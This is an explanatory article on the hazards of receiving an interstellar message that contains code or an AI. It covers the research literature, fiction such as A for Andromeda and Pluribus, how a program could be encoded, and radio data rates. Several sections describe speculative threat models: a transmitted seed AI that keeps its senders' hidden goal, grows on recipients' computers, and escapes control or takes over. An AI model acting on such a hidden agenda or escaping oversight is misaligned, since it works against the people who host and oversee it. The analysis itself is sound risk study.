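# Hazards of receiving an interstellar message that contains code or artificial intelligence

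## What a message from space could carry, and how it could do harm

Astronomers have searched for signals from other civilizations since 1960 and have found none. Physicists, engineers and people who study risks of human extinction have written most of the small literature on what would happen if a search found a message, including whether the information in it could harm its recipients without any spacecraft or weapon. All of this is speculation because nobody has an alien message to test the idea on, but it concerns radio signals, computer programs and human decisions, which people know a fair amount about.

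The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) involves only observation. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) defines it as a search for technosignatures, meaning observable evidence of technology that extraterrestrial beings built or used, such as a narrow-band radio signal, laser light or an artefact. *SETI@home* (2025), a paper on a project that analysed telescope data on volunteers' home computers, divides radio searches into sky surveys, which cover a large part of the sky, and targeted searches, which point at individual stars or galaxies. Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) is the deliberate sending of signals to possible civilizations elsewhere. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such transmission to 1962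 and says it was aimed at Venus. The Academy's declaration treats METI as a separate subject.

Recent searches, like earlier ones, have found no alien signal. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for excess radio emission from stars within about 330 light-years. Among the stars where an artificial source could have stood out, one passed the test for steady emission, compared with 1.3 expected by chance, and three showed up in at least one round of observations, compared with 1.9 expected by chance. The SETI@home volunteers' computers logged 12 billion brief blips of energy, which the project's team narrowed over ten years to 100 that deserve a second look. According to EarthSky, the project's co-founder David Anderson does not expect to find an alien signal among them.

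Fiction writers have described harmful messages from space since 1961, but the non-fiction literature is small. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such a message in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Richard Carrigan, a physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, contributed *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) to a 2002 conference and published a second paper in 2006. Centauri Dreams summarised the second paper in *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006). Alexey Turchin, who writes on extinction risks, posted a draft titled *Is SETI Dangerous?* in 2008 and published the finished article, *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, in 2018. Hippke and Learned's *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* also came out in 2018. An online essay reviewed the argument in 2022.

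### Why the hazard belongs to listening

The usual worry about METI is that a transmission gives away Earth's position to someone dangerous. If they were 100 light-years away, the signal would take a century to reach them, and anything they sent back would take at least another century. A message already on its way to Earth would take effect when somebody read it, and its senders may have transmitted it before there were any people. Hippke and Learned also point out that a malicious message costs its senders less than battleships would.

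Turchin goes further, arguing that listening is more dangerous than sending because the harm would be immediate and could come from much farther away, and so from many more stars. Separately, he argues that malicious signals are the ones most likely to reach Earth. The points about speed and range seem right, but they don't establish that listening is more dangerous. An armed visitor would need no help from people on Earth, whereas most of the harmful messages described so far do nothing until the recipients decode them and act on them. The two risks also overlap, since a reply to a METI transmission would be a received message like any other.

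### A tone and a message

Many of the detections astronomers hope for would contain nothing to decode. The simplest radio signal is a pure tone, a wave of the form *x*(*t*) = *A* sin(2π*ft* + φ), where *A* is the strength of the wave, *f* its frequency and φ the point in its cycle at which it starts. Once a telescope has measured those three numbers, further recording adds no information. The SETI League treats such a tone as a one-bit message, "here I am". To send more, a transmitter has to vary *A*, *f* or φ in a pattern, which engineers call modulation.

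The Arecibo message, which astronomers sent from Puerto Rico toward a star cluster in 1974, switched between two frequencies to encode 1,679 ones and zeros. That number is the product of the primes 23 and 73, a hint that the recipient should arrange the bits in a rectangle, where they form a crude picture. A laser can encode bits in the timing of its pulses. In a 2020 example from Brian McConnell, a computer engineer who works on interstellar communication, each pulse lasts 1, 2, 3 or 4 nanoseconds, which encodes two bits, and the gap between pulses takes one of 256 values, which encodes eight more.

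The faster a transmitter modulates a wave, the wider the band of frequencies over which its power spreads, and the harder the signal is to pick out of the noise. Radio SETI has mostly looked for very narrowband signals, because no known natural source emits them. Croft notes that a signal spread over thousands or billions of hertz is effectively invisible to software that searches for signals about one hertz wide.

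A radio search that detects a modulated transmitter may well lose the message. In a 2003 Space.com article, *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute explained that radio searches average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes, which smooths away any fast pattern. Searches for laser flashes have less of this accidental protection, because their detectors could record a long run of ones and zeros. Croft's search avoids the blind spot of narrow-band searches by measuring all the power between 2 and 4 gigahertz, but a measurement of total power would detect a transmitter without recovering any of its message.

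In 1977 a telescope in Ohio recorded a strong burst known as the Wow! signal. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) points out that the recording holds no detectable information. If the burst was artificial, the telescope may have picked up only its raw energy and missed any modulation. Michael Garrett, vice-chair of the Academy's SETI committee, told Cooper that the impact of a detection depends a lot on whether the signal is a monotone or contains information. A monotone might upset people by existing, but it would contain nothing to decode, run or build, so it would pose almost none of the hazards discussed here.

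In Turchin's scenario, the senders set up a beacon, a strong and obviously artificial signal that astronomers would notice from far away, and a much weaker transmitter nearby to send the data. Someone would then have to decide to point a bigger telescope at the spot and record the data, which astronomers would very likely do.

### A program is also data

A computer stores pictures, text and programs in the same way, as ones and zeros, so the digits alone don't show which of these a message contains. The difference lies in what the computer does with them, such as displaying a picture or running a program. Anyone who can transmit a picture can therefore transmit a program, provided that the recipients can work out what the instructions mean. McConnell thinks that about a dozen symbols from mathematics and logic would be enough to define a programming language, and that programs written in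 it could be arbitrarily complex and possibly intelligent. The recipients could run these programs without alien hardware by writing an emulator, which makes an ordinary computer behave like the machine that the message describes.

The line between reading a message and running it is less clean than it looks. Hippke and Learned start from the easy case, a black-and-white pixel map. People can print that on paper, and any harm then has to come from its meaning. But the senders of a large message would probably compress it, and the instructions for decompressing it are themselves a program, with billions of steps that nobody could work through by hand. Even the typesetting software that mathematicians use for their equations is a complete programming language. Someone who only wanted to see the formulas could end up executing alien code. (Whether the code could do anything from there is another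 matter.)

Artificial intelligence, software that does things that otherwise take human thought, can be transmitted just as well. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is stored as files containing a very long list of numbers and a much shorter program that does arithmetic on them. Vidal and colleagues mention a proposal to send one between the stars to avoid the long wait for replies. A question and its answer might take centuries to travel at the speed of light, but people who had received an alien chatbot could ask it billions of questions on the spot. Cooper reports a similar idea from Garrett, who sees it as a possible benefit of contact. The recipients could not tell from the way an AI arrived whether it was helpful or dangerous.

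The dangerous counterpart is usually a seed AI. Turchin takes the term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and explains it as a minimum program that can learn and improve itself without limit while its primary goal stays unchanged. Transmitting data over interstellar distances is slow, so a sender has reason to transmit a small program and let it grow on the recipients' computers. The unchanged goal is worrying because whatever the program grew into would still pursue its makers' purpose, which the recipients might not know. Turchin adds that such a program would not have to match people at everything, since superhuman skill in a few fields, including electronics, computer science and game theory, might be enough.

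### Four routes to harm

The literature describes four ways the contents of a message could hurt people. They differ mainly in how much the recipients have to do before the harm occurs.

Recipients have to do the least for a message to cause harm if its data attacks the computer that reads it, much as a booby-trapped document can take over the office software that opens it. Such software contains a parser, which turns raw data into a structure the program can use. A flaw in the parser may allow an exploit, which is input that makes the program do something its designers did not intend. *The Ultimate Hacker* discusses this possibility and the standard objection to it, that computers on Earth have idiosyncratic logic and code that no distant sender could know. A reader who commented on the Centauri Dreams article inferred from this objection that if a signal did work as a computer virus, that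 would be strong evidence that it came from Earth.

People could also run a program from the message of their own accord. The same reader called this an interstellar Trojan horse and thought it the more coherent idea, and Turchin agrees, since the senders would not have to know anything about human computers. They could describe a computer of their own. Turchin's version of the message has five parts:

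- a beacon that attracts attention
- a primer that teaches the language of the rest
- bait, which is a promise or threat that gives people a reason to go on
- blueprints for a simple computer
- the program itself

Only the program is strictly necessary. The other parts serve to bring people to the point of running it.

Plans for something physical would work in a similar way, except that people would build the harmful thing themselves, and no program would be needed. It might be a machine or an organism (in the television series *Pluribus* it is a virus). Turchin imagines a recipe for a new source of energy that calls for squeezing ten kilograms of plutonium very quickly, which would affect the whole planet. Any physicist who knows how nuclear weapons work would be suspicious of that recipe. A recipe based on physics or biology that nobody on Earth yet understands would be a more serious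 danger, because no expert would have grounds to suspect it.

Knowledge could be dangerous even without deception. This is an information hazard, a risk that comes from people knowing or spreading something true. Unlike builders who follow treacherous plans, people may understand exactly what they have received. For example, a message could describe a cheap method of mass killing that works, and thousands of people could read it. Hippke and Learned also mention messages whose meaning could cause harm whether or not they are true, such as a threat to make the Sun explode, which could cause panic, or a long text that demoralises the culture that reads it.

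### The links that must all hold

For a message to do serious harm, a series of things has to go wrong in order:

1. A sender exists, or existed when the signal left.
2. The message arrives, and somebody records it with its contents intact.
3. The recipients decode it.
4. They run or build what it contains.
5. What they have run or built is hostile, or at any rate harmful.
6. Nobody can stop it.

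Some routes to harm don't need every link. An exploit doesn't need the fourth link, because the computer acts before anyone has decided to run anything. Dangerous knowledge doesn't need a hostile sender, since an encyclopedia sent in good faith could contain some.

The probability that all six conditions hold could be small. If each had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the overall probability would be 1 in 64. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, it would be 1 in a million. Nobody has real figures for these chances, and the probability of the first condition is completely unknown.

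The likelihood of each link also depends on the others, so it would be a mistake to estimate them separately. A sender who wants people to run a program has good reason to make the signal easy to find and the primer easy to follow, and a capable, hostile sender would have worked hardest on the fourth and sixth links. If such a sender exists, the later links may be much stronger than they would seem for a random signal from a random civilization.

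Decoding is the step for which there is at least some experimental evidence. Vidal and colleagues stress that SETI is primarily about receiving a signal, and that working out its encoding is a separate and extremely difficult task. They describe 2025 work by Zenil and colleagues, who treated the Arecibo message as an unknown string of bits and looked for the layout at which its algorithmic complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it) dipped. The dip showed that the message was a two-dimensional picture. This is encouraging for simple images, but humans composed the Arecibo message, and finding the shape of a picture is much easier than learning a programming language.

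Turchin's scenario also requires a sender near enough to transmit a large amount of data but too far away to come in person, and an AI worth sending that fits into a program small enough to transmit. Without calculating a probability, Turchin calls the required combinations "not very probable" and accepts that the risk may be minor, but takes it seriously because the outcome could be human extinction. Hippke and Learned, also without a calculation, believe that the risk is very small but not zero.

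## The dangerous message in fiction, from A for Andromeda to Pluribus

The best-known early story about a harmful message is *A for Andromeda*, a seven-part television serial that the BBC broadcast in autumn 1961. Fred Hoyle, an astronomer who helped work out how stars make the chemical elements, wrote it with John Elliot of the BBC's script department. Hoyle took the idea from the first radio search for alien signals, which Frank Drake had begun the year before. Many writers have used the premise since. Their plots are useful scenarios because a writer has to decide what arrives, what people do with it and whether anybody can stop them, so a reader can see where, if anywhere, the sequence from signal to harm fails.

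### A computer that designs living things

In *A for Andromeda*, a new British radio telescope picks up a signal from the Andromeda galaxy, and a young scientist, John Fleming, realises that it is a computer program. The signal also contains the design for a more advanced computer and data for that computer to process. The government builds the machine at a military base in Scotland. The machine first produces instructions for making living cells, which a biologist follows. After Fleming's colleague Christine dies of an electric shock while gripping the machine's terminals, it produces instructions for making a human embryo. The embryo grows into a copy of Christine, whom the staff name Andromeda.

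Fleming becomes suspicious early but keeps losing the argument because the machine is so useful. Andromeda designs missiles that shoot down foreign weapons crossing Britain, and then an enzyme that heals injured cells. The government signs a deal with an international company for the rights to the enzyme. In Turchin's summary, greed for the technology overcomes the initial suspicion.

Fleming and Andromeda stop the threat only at the last stage. He destroys the computer with an axe, and she burns the copies of the message so that nobody can rebuild it. The transmission from space has already stopped, so nobody can record it again. This works because the message is in one safe. If observatories around the world had recorded the signal, destroying the computer would have achieved very little. Even the secrecy proves incomplete, since the company owns a duplicate of the machine in the 1962 sequel,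 *The Andromeda Breakthrough*.

The audience for *A for Andromeda* grew from 7.5 million for the first episode to 12.9 million by the end, although *The Sunday Times* found nothing exciting in the serial. One viewer wrote to the *Radio Times* to explain that DNA was a real substance.

The film *Species* (1995) keeps the manufactured organism but leaves out the computer. Astronomers receive instructions for making limitless fuel and conclude that the senders are friendly. They also receive some alien DNA and directions for combining it with human DNA. Scientists follow the directions and raise the resulting hybrid, Sil, in a sealed chamber. When they become alarmed and try to gas her, she breaks out and goes on a killing spree while trying to breed. Their mistake comes earlier, when they trust the senders because of the fuel. Working fuel instructions are good evidence that the senders know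 chemistry but poor evidence of what they want, because a hostile sender would have just as much reason to include them.

### Messages that turn out to be harmless, or unreadable

The signal in Stanisław Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968) is a repeating stream of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. The American government gathers scientists at a secret site in the Nevada desert to decode it. They use a small part of it as a recipe for a jelly-like substance. Two of them fear that they have found a way to set off a nuclear explosion at a distance, and they keep quiet until further experiments show that the effect is too inaccurate for a weapon. Nobody ever finds out what the message means, and some characters doubt that anyone sent it. Cooper thinks real life could quite possibly go the same way.

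In Lem's novel, the chain breaks at decoding, but only partly, because people who understand a tiny fraction of a message can still make something from it. "Decoded" and "not decoded" are therefore too crude as categories.

In James Gunn's *The Listeners* (1972), a signal arrives from a planet of the star Capella. People answer it, and 90 years later they receive all the knowledge of the Capellans, who are extinct but whose automatic transmitters still work. The message does no harm because nothing in it is hostile. The senders' extinction alone wouldn't make a message safe, though, since a malicious transmission could also outlast the people who set it up.

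In Carl Sagan's *Contact* (1985), astronomers detect a signal with instructions for building a machine, but nobody knows what the machine does. Some characters suspect that it is a weapon, and others that it is the work of the devil. According to Turchin, they build it because they decide that the aliens could destroy life on Earth in simpler ways. The machine takes a small crew across the galaxy to meet the aliens and brings them home. Cooper describes the novel as a counter-argument to such fears. Sagan, an astronomer, believed that any species that had lasted long enough to spend large amounts of energy on interstellar signals must be peaceful.

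The characters' argument is a good one inside the novel. Beings who can move people across the galaxy through wormholes, which are shortcuts through space, could presumably have delivered a bomb. It doesn't carry over to a sender who can reach Earth only by signal, because for that sender a treacherous blueprint may be the simplest way available. Turchin's scenario assumes just such a sender. (Whether anyone should build a machine that they can't check is a separate matter, and the happy ending doesn't settle it.)

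### Archives and crystals

Two later novels do without a radio signal. In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), curiosity leads human researchers to travel to an ancient, abandoned data archive and start it up. The archive provides translation keys and recipes, which they follow on a local network they believe to be safe. They wake a superintelligence, the Blight, which escapes and takes over one civilisation after another. A countermeasure from the same archive eventually stops it, at a terrible cost to everyone in that part of the galaxy.

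David Brin's *Existence* (2012) begins when an astronaut clearing debris from Earth orbit catches a crystal. It contains simulated minds from several alien species, who invite people to join them by adding human minds and launching many copies. The characters gradually work out that the crystals behave like chain letters, which survive by getting each recipient to pass them on, however much this harms the recipient. A second crystal, whose occupant calls the first group liars, helps people resist. In most of the other stories, the recipients have no second source to compare with the first.

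### The virus in Pluribus

Vince Gilligan's series *Pluribus* began on Apple TV in November 2025. Astronomers at a radio observatory in New Mexico detect a repeating 78-second signal from a planetary system about 600 light-years away. The signal encodes a sequence of RNA, the molecule that some viruses use for their genes instead of DNA. Government scientists make the RNA and test it on a range of organisms. More than a year into the work, a rat bites a researcher in an army laboratory, and the infected staff begin working together to spread the virus, which soon joins nearly everyone on Earth into a single contented mind. Some 886 million people die in the process, and 13 are immune. The joined people plan to build a giant antenna and send the signal on to other planets.

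The series won six Primetime Emmy Awards in 2026. PLOS's *Apple TV’s Pluribus Offers a Compelling, if Tired, Plot, With Dubious Science* (2026) reviews it favorably but suggests that the writers should have consulted a scientist or two. It mainly criticizes a later part of the plot, in which the hive mind wants to obtain stem cells from the heroine's frozen eggs. An egg has one set of chromosomes and a stem cell has two, and it would be much easier to start with skin or blood. The review's only comment on the signal is that it "somehow" encodes RNA.

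That "somehow" is the easy part, because RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, which a message written in four symbols can represent. If the recipients guessed this but didn't know which symbol stood for which block, there would be 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match them, or 48 if they also didn't know which direction to read in, and a laboratory could make all 48.

It is much less likely that the result would infect anybody. Cooper argues that viruses that affect people have become highly attuned to human biology over billions of years of shared evolution, so an alien one probably wouldn't work. The physicist Paul Davies made the same point about natural viruses on other planets, telling The Guardian that the dangerous viruses are the ones closely adapted to their hosts, as Futurism reported.

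A virus has to match its host in several ways. The host's cells read RNA three letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets stands either for one of 20 amino acids, the components of proteins, or for an instruction to stop. Life on Earth shares almost exactly the same table of triplets and their meanings, but life elsewhere might use a different one, and a sequence written for that table would produce useless protein in a human cell. The virus must also have a surface that fits some molecule on the outside of the cell, or it won't get in. Some viruses on Earth infect hundreds of species, but those species share the table and much of their cellular machinery, so they are weak evidence of how an alien virus would fare. The virus in *Pluribus* must also rebuild people's brains in a very particular way.

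These objections apply to a virus that evolved somewhere else, or one whose designers were guessing, but not to one whose designers knew their target. Anyone who had a human genome and a few human cells to experiment on could write a sequence to fit, as human virologists already can to some extent. Senders 600 light-years away would have difficulty getting either. A signal that arrived in 2025 would have left around 1425, when the senders would have been seeing light that left Earth around 825. They might have learned from that light that the planet had oxygen and plants, but they would have needed a probe or a sample to learn the shape of a protein on a human cell.

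*A for Andromeda* already had another way around this problem. Its message contains a program, which can study its hosts after it arrives, whereas a fixed sequence has to be right when it is sent. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so Hoyle's senders transmitted before humans existed. Their machine makes a human body only after Christine has died at its terminals, and the body is a copy of hers. In *Pluribus*, the hive mind similarly learns to tailor the virus to each immune person using that person's own stem cells. But the first infection has to succeed without such help, which is the weakest part of the plot. Cooper also concludes that an alien AI would be a far greater risk than an alien virus.

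Few SETI scientists seem to have commented publicly on the series, but Garrett told Cooper that the concern behind it is legitimate. Cooper adds that scientists in the field, including Garrett, broadly agree that SETI isn't dangerous, and compares its small risk to that of crossing a road. The comparison is reassuring but a little unfair, because people know roughly how often pedestrians are hit and have no such figure for SETI.

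### From novels into the journals

Turchin's 2018 article opens with the plot of *A for Andromeda* and lists Hoyle's novel first in its references. (In Turchin's summary, the girl dies when the computer is destroyed, but in the television version she lives long enough afterwards to burn the plans.) The message Turchin then describes, which contains a computer design and a program, is recognisably Hoyle's. The main change is that Turchin puts the bait, in the form of promises or threats, in the message itself, while Hoyle's machine offers gifts only after people have switched it on.

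Carrigan, the Fermilab physicist, also came to the subject through fiction. *The Siren Stars*, a novel he wrote with Nancy Carrigan, was serialized in the magazine *Analog* in 1970, more than 30 years before the first of the papers on contaminated signals. The 2006 paper still uses the image of the Sirens. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Carrigan suggests putting wax in the programmers' ears and tying the chief astronomer to the receiving tower, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. Gregory Benford, also a physicist, who wrote the short story "The Hydrogen Wall", points out in a comment under that article that a complex message could be an AI, which would then pursue its designers' goals on Earth.

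The benign stories also have roots in science. Gunn drew on *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, a popular 1960s book by Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, and Sagan later named *The Listeners* as an inspiration for *Contact*.

Readers also recall these plots when they encounter the technical argument. In *Malware from Space*, Schneier (2018) posted the abstract of Hippke and Learned's paper on a computer security blog and remarked that enslavement by malicious AIs seemed more likely. The first commenter remembered a novel in which evil aliens transmit instructions for building a malicious AI, and people follow them. Others mentioned Lem, Vinge, Brin and *Species*. One reader gave a blunter version of the argument from *Contact*, that aliens who wanted to destroy civilisation could just throw rocks at it.

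Because the novels and the papers have borrowed so much from each other, the resemblance between them is not independent support for either. Turchin and Carrigan, for example, did not come up with Hoyle's scenario on their own.

### What a plot is evidence for

A well-made story can show that a scenario is coherent. Before 1961, it might not have been obvious that a radio signal could lead to a living creature in a Scottish laboratory without anyone crossing space, but Hoyle and Elliot set out steps by which it could. Stories can also show that a safeguard is weak, as when a single leak ends the secrecy around Fleming's machine.

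These stories are much worse as a guide to probability. A detail that makes a story more convincing, such as the rat bite in *Pluribus*, is also one more thing that would have to happen. Writers can also make a doubtful step succeed because they need the next scene. The PLOS reviewer once attended a workshop at the American Film Institute where the scientists learned straight away that "the science doesn't matter" to whether a film is exciting. Gilligan started with a man whom everyone in the world suddenly adored and added the signal later to keep the story grounded, so its success in the plot was never in doubt.

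The plots also lean toward disaster. Of the eight stories described here, five involve a message or artefact that does harm, or would if people went along with it. That proportion reflects what writers like to write and producers like to buy, since a story in which astronomers detect only a pure tone would be hard to sell.

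## Fitting a program and its computer into a signal

Senders would have to convey working code to recipients who share no language or hardware with them and can't ask questions. A few people have sketched ways to do this, and one has written much of such a message, so it is possible to check the steps and do the calculations.

### From a beacon to a circuit diagram

In Turchin's scenario, the data transmitter near the beacon sends the same stream of ones and zeros repeatedly. Receivers are unlikely to tune in at the beginning, but the repetition lets them collect the whole message. Turchin thinks one pass should take less than a year.

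The stream opens with pictures. The sender cuts each picture into rows of dots and transmits the rows in order, with a marker at the end of each row and another at the end of the picture. Recipients who notice the same string of bits after every 500 others can start a new row each time it appears. They could probably reconstruct the pictures without markers too. McConnell (2021), in *Communicating With Aliens*, points out that they need to guess only a few things, mainly the length of a row and the number of bits per dot. A photograph of a planet would help them check their guesses, because a wrong one can stretch the planet's round disc into an ellipse.

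The sender next transmits photographs of electronic parts, such as transistors and resistors, each beside a symbol. The sender then uses the symbols to draw the circuit of a simple computer and transmits a program for it, perhaps on a separate frequency.

The photographs look like the weakest step, because we might not recognise an alien part. Turchin argues that anyone with a radio receiver will recognise radio parts, but human engineers went from glass valves to microscopic transistors within a few decades. The sender doesn't need to show what the parts look like, though. A logic gate is a component that turns one or two input bits into an output bit, and four short lines of ones and zeros can completely define any two-input gate.

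### Why a very simple computer is enough

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. It follows a finite table of rules, which can also be written on a tape. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a new state. Turing showed that a single machine *U* can read the table of any other machine *M*, look up the right row at each step, and do whatever *M* would have done. In symbols, *U*(*M*, *x*) = *M*(*x*) for every machine *M* and every input *x*. Such a machine is called universal. Since a Turing machine can imitate an ordinary computer step by step, a universal one can run any program an ordinary computer can, given enough time and tape.

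A universal computer needs very little hardware. An engineer can build all its logic from one type of gate, such as a gate that computes "A unless B", which is 1 when A is 1 and B is 0, and otherwise 0. "1 unless B" is the opposite of B, and "A unless (1 unless B)" is 1 only when A and B are both 1. These give "not" and "and", which are enough to build every other logical operation and, with some memory, a computer. Turchin estimates that a circuit diagram for a Turing machine needs only a few tens of transistors or logic elements, and mentions that someone has built such a machine from Lego.

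The software can be just as small. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022) presents an interpreter (a program that carries out instructions written in some language) for a minimal universal language. The interpreter occupies 383 bytes, which would take about half a minute to send at 100 bits a second. An alien couldn't transmit that particular file, because it consists of instructions for one family of human processors, but its size shows how little a sender would have to explain.

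A simple machine is slow because it may need thousands of steps for something that a modern chip does in one. Turchin answers that people would emulate the machine on fast computers, and that the first program could describe a better machine to run the rest. Even if the alien code still ran a thousand times slower than its designers intended, an hour's work would take six weeks, so the delay would offer little protection.

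### A message that people have written

Paul Fitzpatrick, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created CosmicOS, a message that recipients are supposed to read mainly by running it. The CosmicOS paper *Coding for contact* presents a version that is 303,242 symbols long and uses only four distinct symbols, which in the original encoding are the binary digits 0 and 1 and a pair of brackets. At two bits per symbol, this version takes up about 76 kilobytes, or an estimated 25 after compression.

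The human-readable source contains words and signs, but the transmitted form can use numbers instead. A CosmicOS post from 2014 gives the example (= 20 (+ 5 15)), which becomes (2 20 (10 5 15)). The first number in each bracket refers to a slot in memory. Slot 2 holds the equality test, and slot 10 holds addition. The recipient learns what the slots do from many examples.

CosmicOS's earlier home page explains that each statement in the message is true if the recipient has the rules right. Somebody who took slot 10 for multiplication would find that 5 × 15 isn't 20 and try another idea. This is a big advantage over a picture or a poem, where a wrong reading may never lead to a contradiction.

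The message starts with arithmetic, then covers conditionals ("if this, then that"), lists and sets, and a model of a Turing machine. It then describes some chemical elements and simulates circuits built from "unless" gates. The earlier version also contained a very small interpreter for the instructions that Java programs use, and a tiny game to run on it.

McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, lists what such a language needs:

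- brackets or some other separator
- basic arithmetic
- comparisons, such as "greater than"
- branching, which chooses between two instructions
- a way to read and write memory
- a way to define functions and use them again

A primer can teach each symbol through examples that let recipients work out its meaning. If 1 ? 2 = 3, 2 ? 2 = 4 and 4 ? 0 = 4, the question mark must mean addition. Once recipients know arithmetic, the sender can define the sine of an angle *x* as *x* − *x*³/6 + *x*⁵/120 and so on, then use a single symbol for it. McConnell estimates that a simulation of how the thousand most significant objects in a solar system move under gravity would take less than 100 kilobytes, including their starting positions and speeds.

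### How long it would take to send

At Turchin's rate of 100 bits a second, a year's transmission comes to about 3.2 gigabits, or nearly 400 megabytes. The figure in Turchin's article, around 1 gigabit, is too low. Carrigan assumed a channel a thousand times faster, at 100 kilobits a second. Centauri Dreams reported Carrigan's estimates of the sizes of various things a civilization might send.

| Content | Size | At 100 bits/s | At 100 kilobits/s |
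|---|---|---|---|
| CosmicOS, uncompressed | 76 kilobytes | 1 hour 41 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Human genome, effective content | 0.05 gigabytes | 46 days | 67 minutes |
| Desktop operating system | 1 gigabyte | 2.5 years | 22 hours |
| Education through graduate school | 1–10 gigabytes | 2.5–25 years | 22 hours to 9 days |
| A lifetime of images, one a minute | 1,000 gigabytes | 2,500 years | 2.5 years |
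| All the world's information, with a profile of every person | 25 exabytes | 63 billion years | 63 million years |

The last row, an exabyte, is a billion gigabytes, which is far too much to send at either speed. The row above it, a thousand gigabytes, is a terabyte, about the size of a large AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A sender could transmit those weights in about two and a half years over Carrigan's channel, but would need more than 2,300 years over Turchin's.

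Nobody knows how small a seed AI could be. *Xenology*, a textbook on extraterrestrial life, reports a guess by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a message of 10,000 to 100,000 bits could count as "intelligent" in the right setting. A terabyte is 80 million times the upper figure. The human genome makes a low number more plausible, since 50 megabytes is apparently enough to specify a brain that can learn. But the genome works inside a living cell, which supplies a lot of machinery that a signal would not carry, and the brain then needs years of experience.

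Compression would let a sender transmit much more over a slow channel. McConnell compresses a photograph of the Earth from 27 megabytes to 0.4, with some loss of detail. At 100 bits a second, that cuts the transmission time from 25 days to nine hours. The sender would then have to include a decompression program, which carries the danger that Hippke and Learned point out.

### What limits the rate

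Radio waves spread out as they travel, so the power that a receiving antenna collects falls with the square of the distance. Larger antennas help at both ends, because one concentrates the beam and the other catches more of it. Shorter waves also make a tighter beam. Wilson, in *The search for extraterrestrial intelligence*, puts a targeted transmission at a wavelength of 1 centimetre at 100 times the effectiveness of one at 10. Put together, the power received is

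*P* × *A*₁ × *A*₂ / (λ² × *d*²),

where *P* is the transmitter's power, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the effective areas of the antennas, λ is the wavelength and *d* is the distance.

The received signal is mixed with noise, a random hiss from the sky and the receiver's own electronics. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved that reliable communication needs a minimum energy per bit, whatever the code. This minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature that describes the noise. Dividing the received power by this energy gives the highest possible bit rate.

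Suppose each side has a dish like the 305-metre one at Arecibo, with an effective area of 50,000 square metres, and the sender uses one megawatt at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. With a noise temperature of 20 kelvin, the limit at 40 light-years is about 100 kilobits a second, which is Carrigan's figure. At 1,000 light-years it is about 160 bits a second, close to Turchin's. From the Andromeda galaxy, where Hoyle put the senders, the same equipment would deliver one bit every 11 hours, and a sender who wanted 100 kilobits a second would need some 200 times the power that humanity uses. Turchin suggests another method for such distances. A civilization could enclose a billion stars in energy collectors and use them as the dots of a picture, which would carry about a gigabyte. (If each star is simply on or off, that is a gigabit, an eighth as much.)

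Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, rejects Carrigan's idea of an alien computer virus but finds nothing wrong with the calculation of the radio link, which is some support for it because Leech is a critic. Leech also notes that the beam from such a dish would be only 0.007 degrees wide. At 40 light-years the beam would be about 300 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the sender would have to choose the Sun as its target and keep the antenna pointed at it. A megawatt would not be enough to broadcast to the whole sky at this rate.

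Other published data rates vary widely. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) limits microwaves to a few thousand bits a second, because thin gas between the stars makes radio sources twinkle. In *What Do You Say to An Extraterrestrial?*, Shostak says that a megabyte a second would be easy at microwave frequencies, and a gigabyte a second possible in the infrared. These figures needn't contradict each other, since twinkling is much worse at longer wavelengths and greater distances, and a sender with more resources can build a faster link. McConnell's example of a pulsed laser sends 2,000 bits a second, which is between Turchin's rate and Carrigan's and would deliver a gigabyte in 46 days.

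### Whether a search would keep the message

In SC Media's *ET could hack internet*, Shostak compared the averaging in radio searches to "a microbe filter" that would screen out any alien virus. Radio searches still largely work this way, but some now keep more than the average.

Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search that began in 2015, runs a survey on the 64 dishes of the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa. In *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (2026), Czech, MacMahon and colleagues explain that the system observes each star for 290 seconds, splits the radio band into channels about one hertz wide, and looks for narrow signals that drift in frequency. When it finds one, it can save a "stamp" of the raw voltages around the signal from every antenna. These voltages follow the wave itself, so they preserve its modulation. *COSMIC* (2023)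 describes a system at the Very Large Array in New Mexico that does the same.

However, a stamp covers only a small range of frequencies. It might preserve a slow pattern on the beacon, but a channel carrying 100 kilobits a second would typically spread over about 100,000 hertz, and in Turchin's scheme it comes from a separate transmitter. Keeping all the raw data is impractical because MeerKAT's antennas can produce 1.75 terabits a second, or about 19 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports that the programme had about 42 petabytes of storage across all its sites in March 2026, which MeerKAT alone would fill in a little over two days. The programme usually deleted the raw voltages from its early surveys at the Green Bank telescope after processing them.

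So a radio survey today would probably detect the beacon and miss the message, much as Shostak said. That would protect people only until someone observed the source again. When the Breakthrough Listen team found a candidate signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, they observed the star again, reanalysed all the data, and eventually traced the signal to human interference. If a candidate survived such checks, astronomers would point every large telescope that could see the source at it. The MeerKAT system already saves all its raw voltages on the rare occasions when it has sole use of the telescope.

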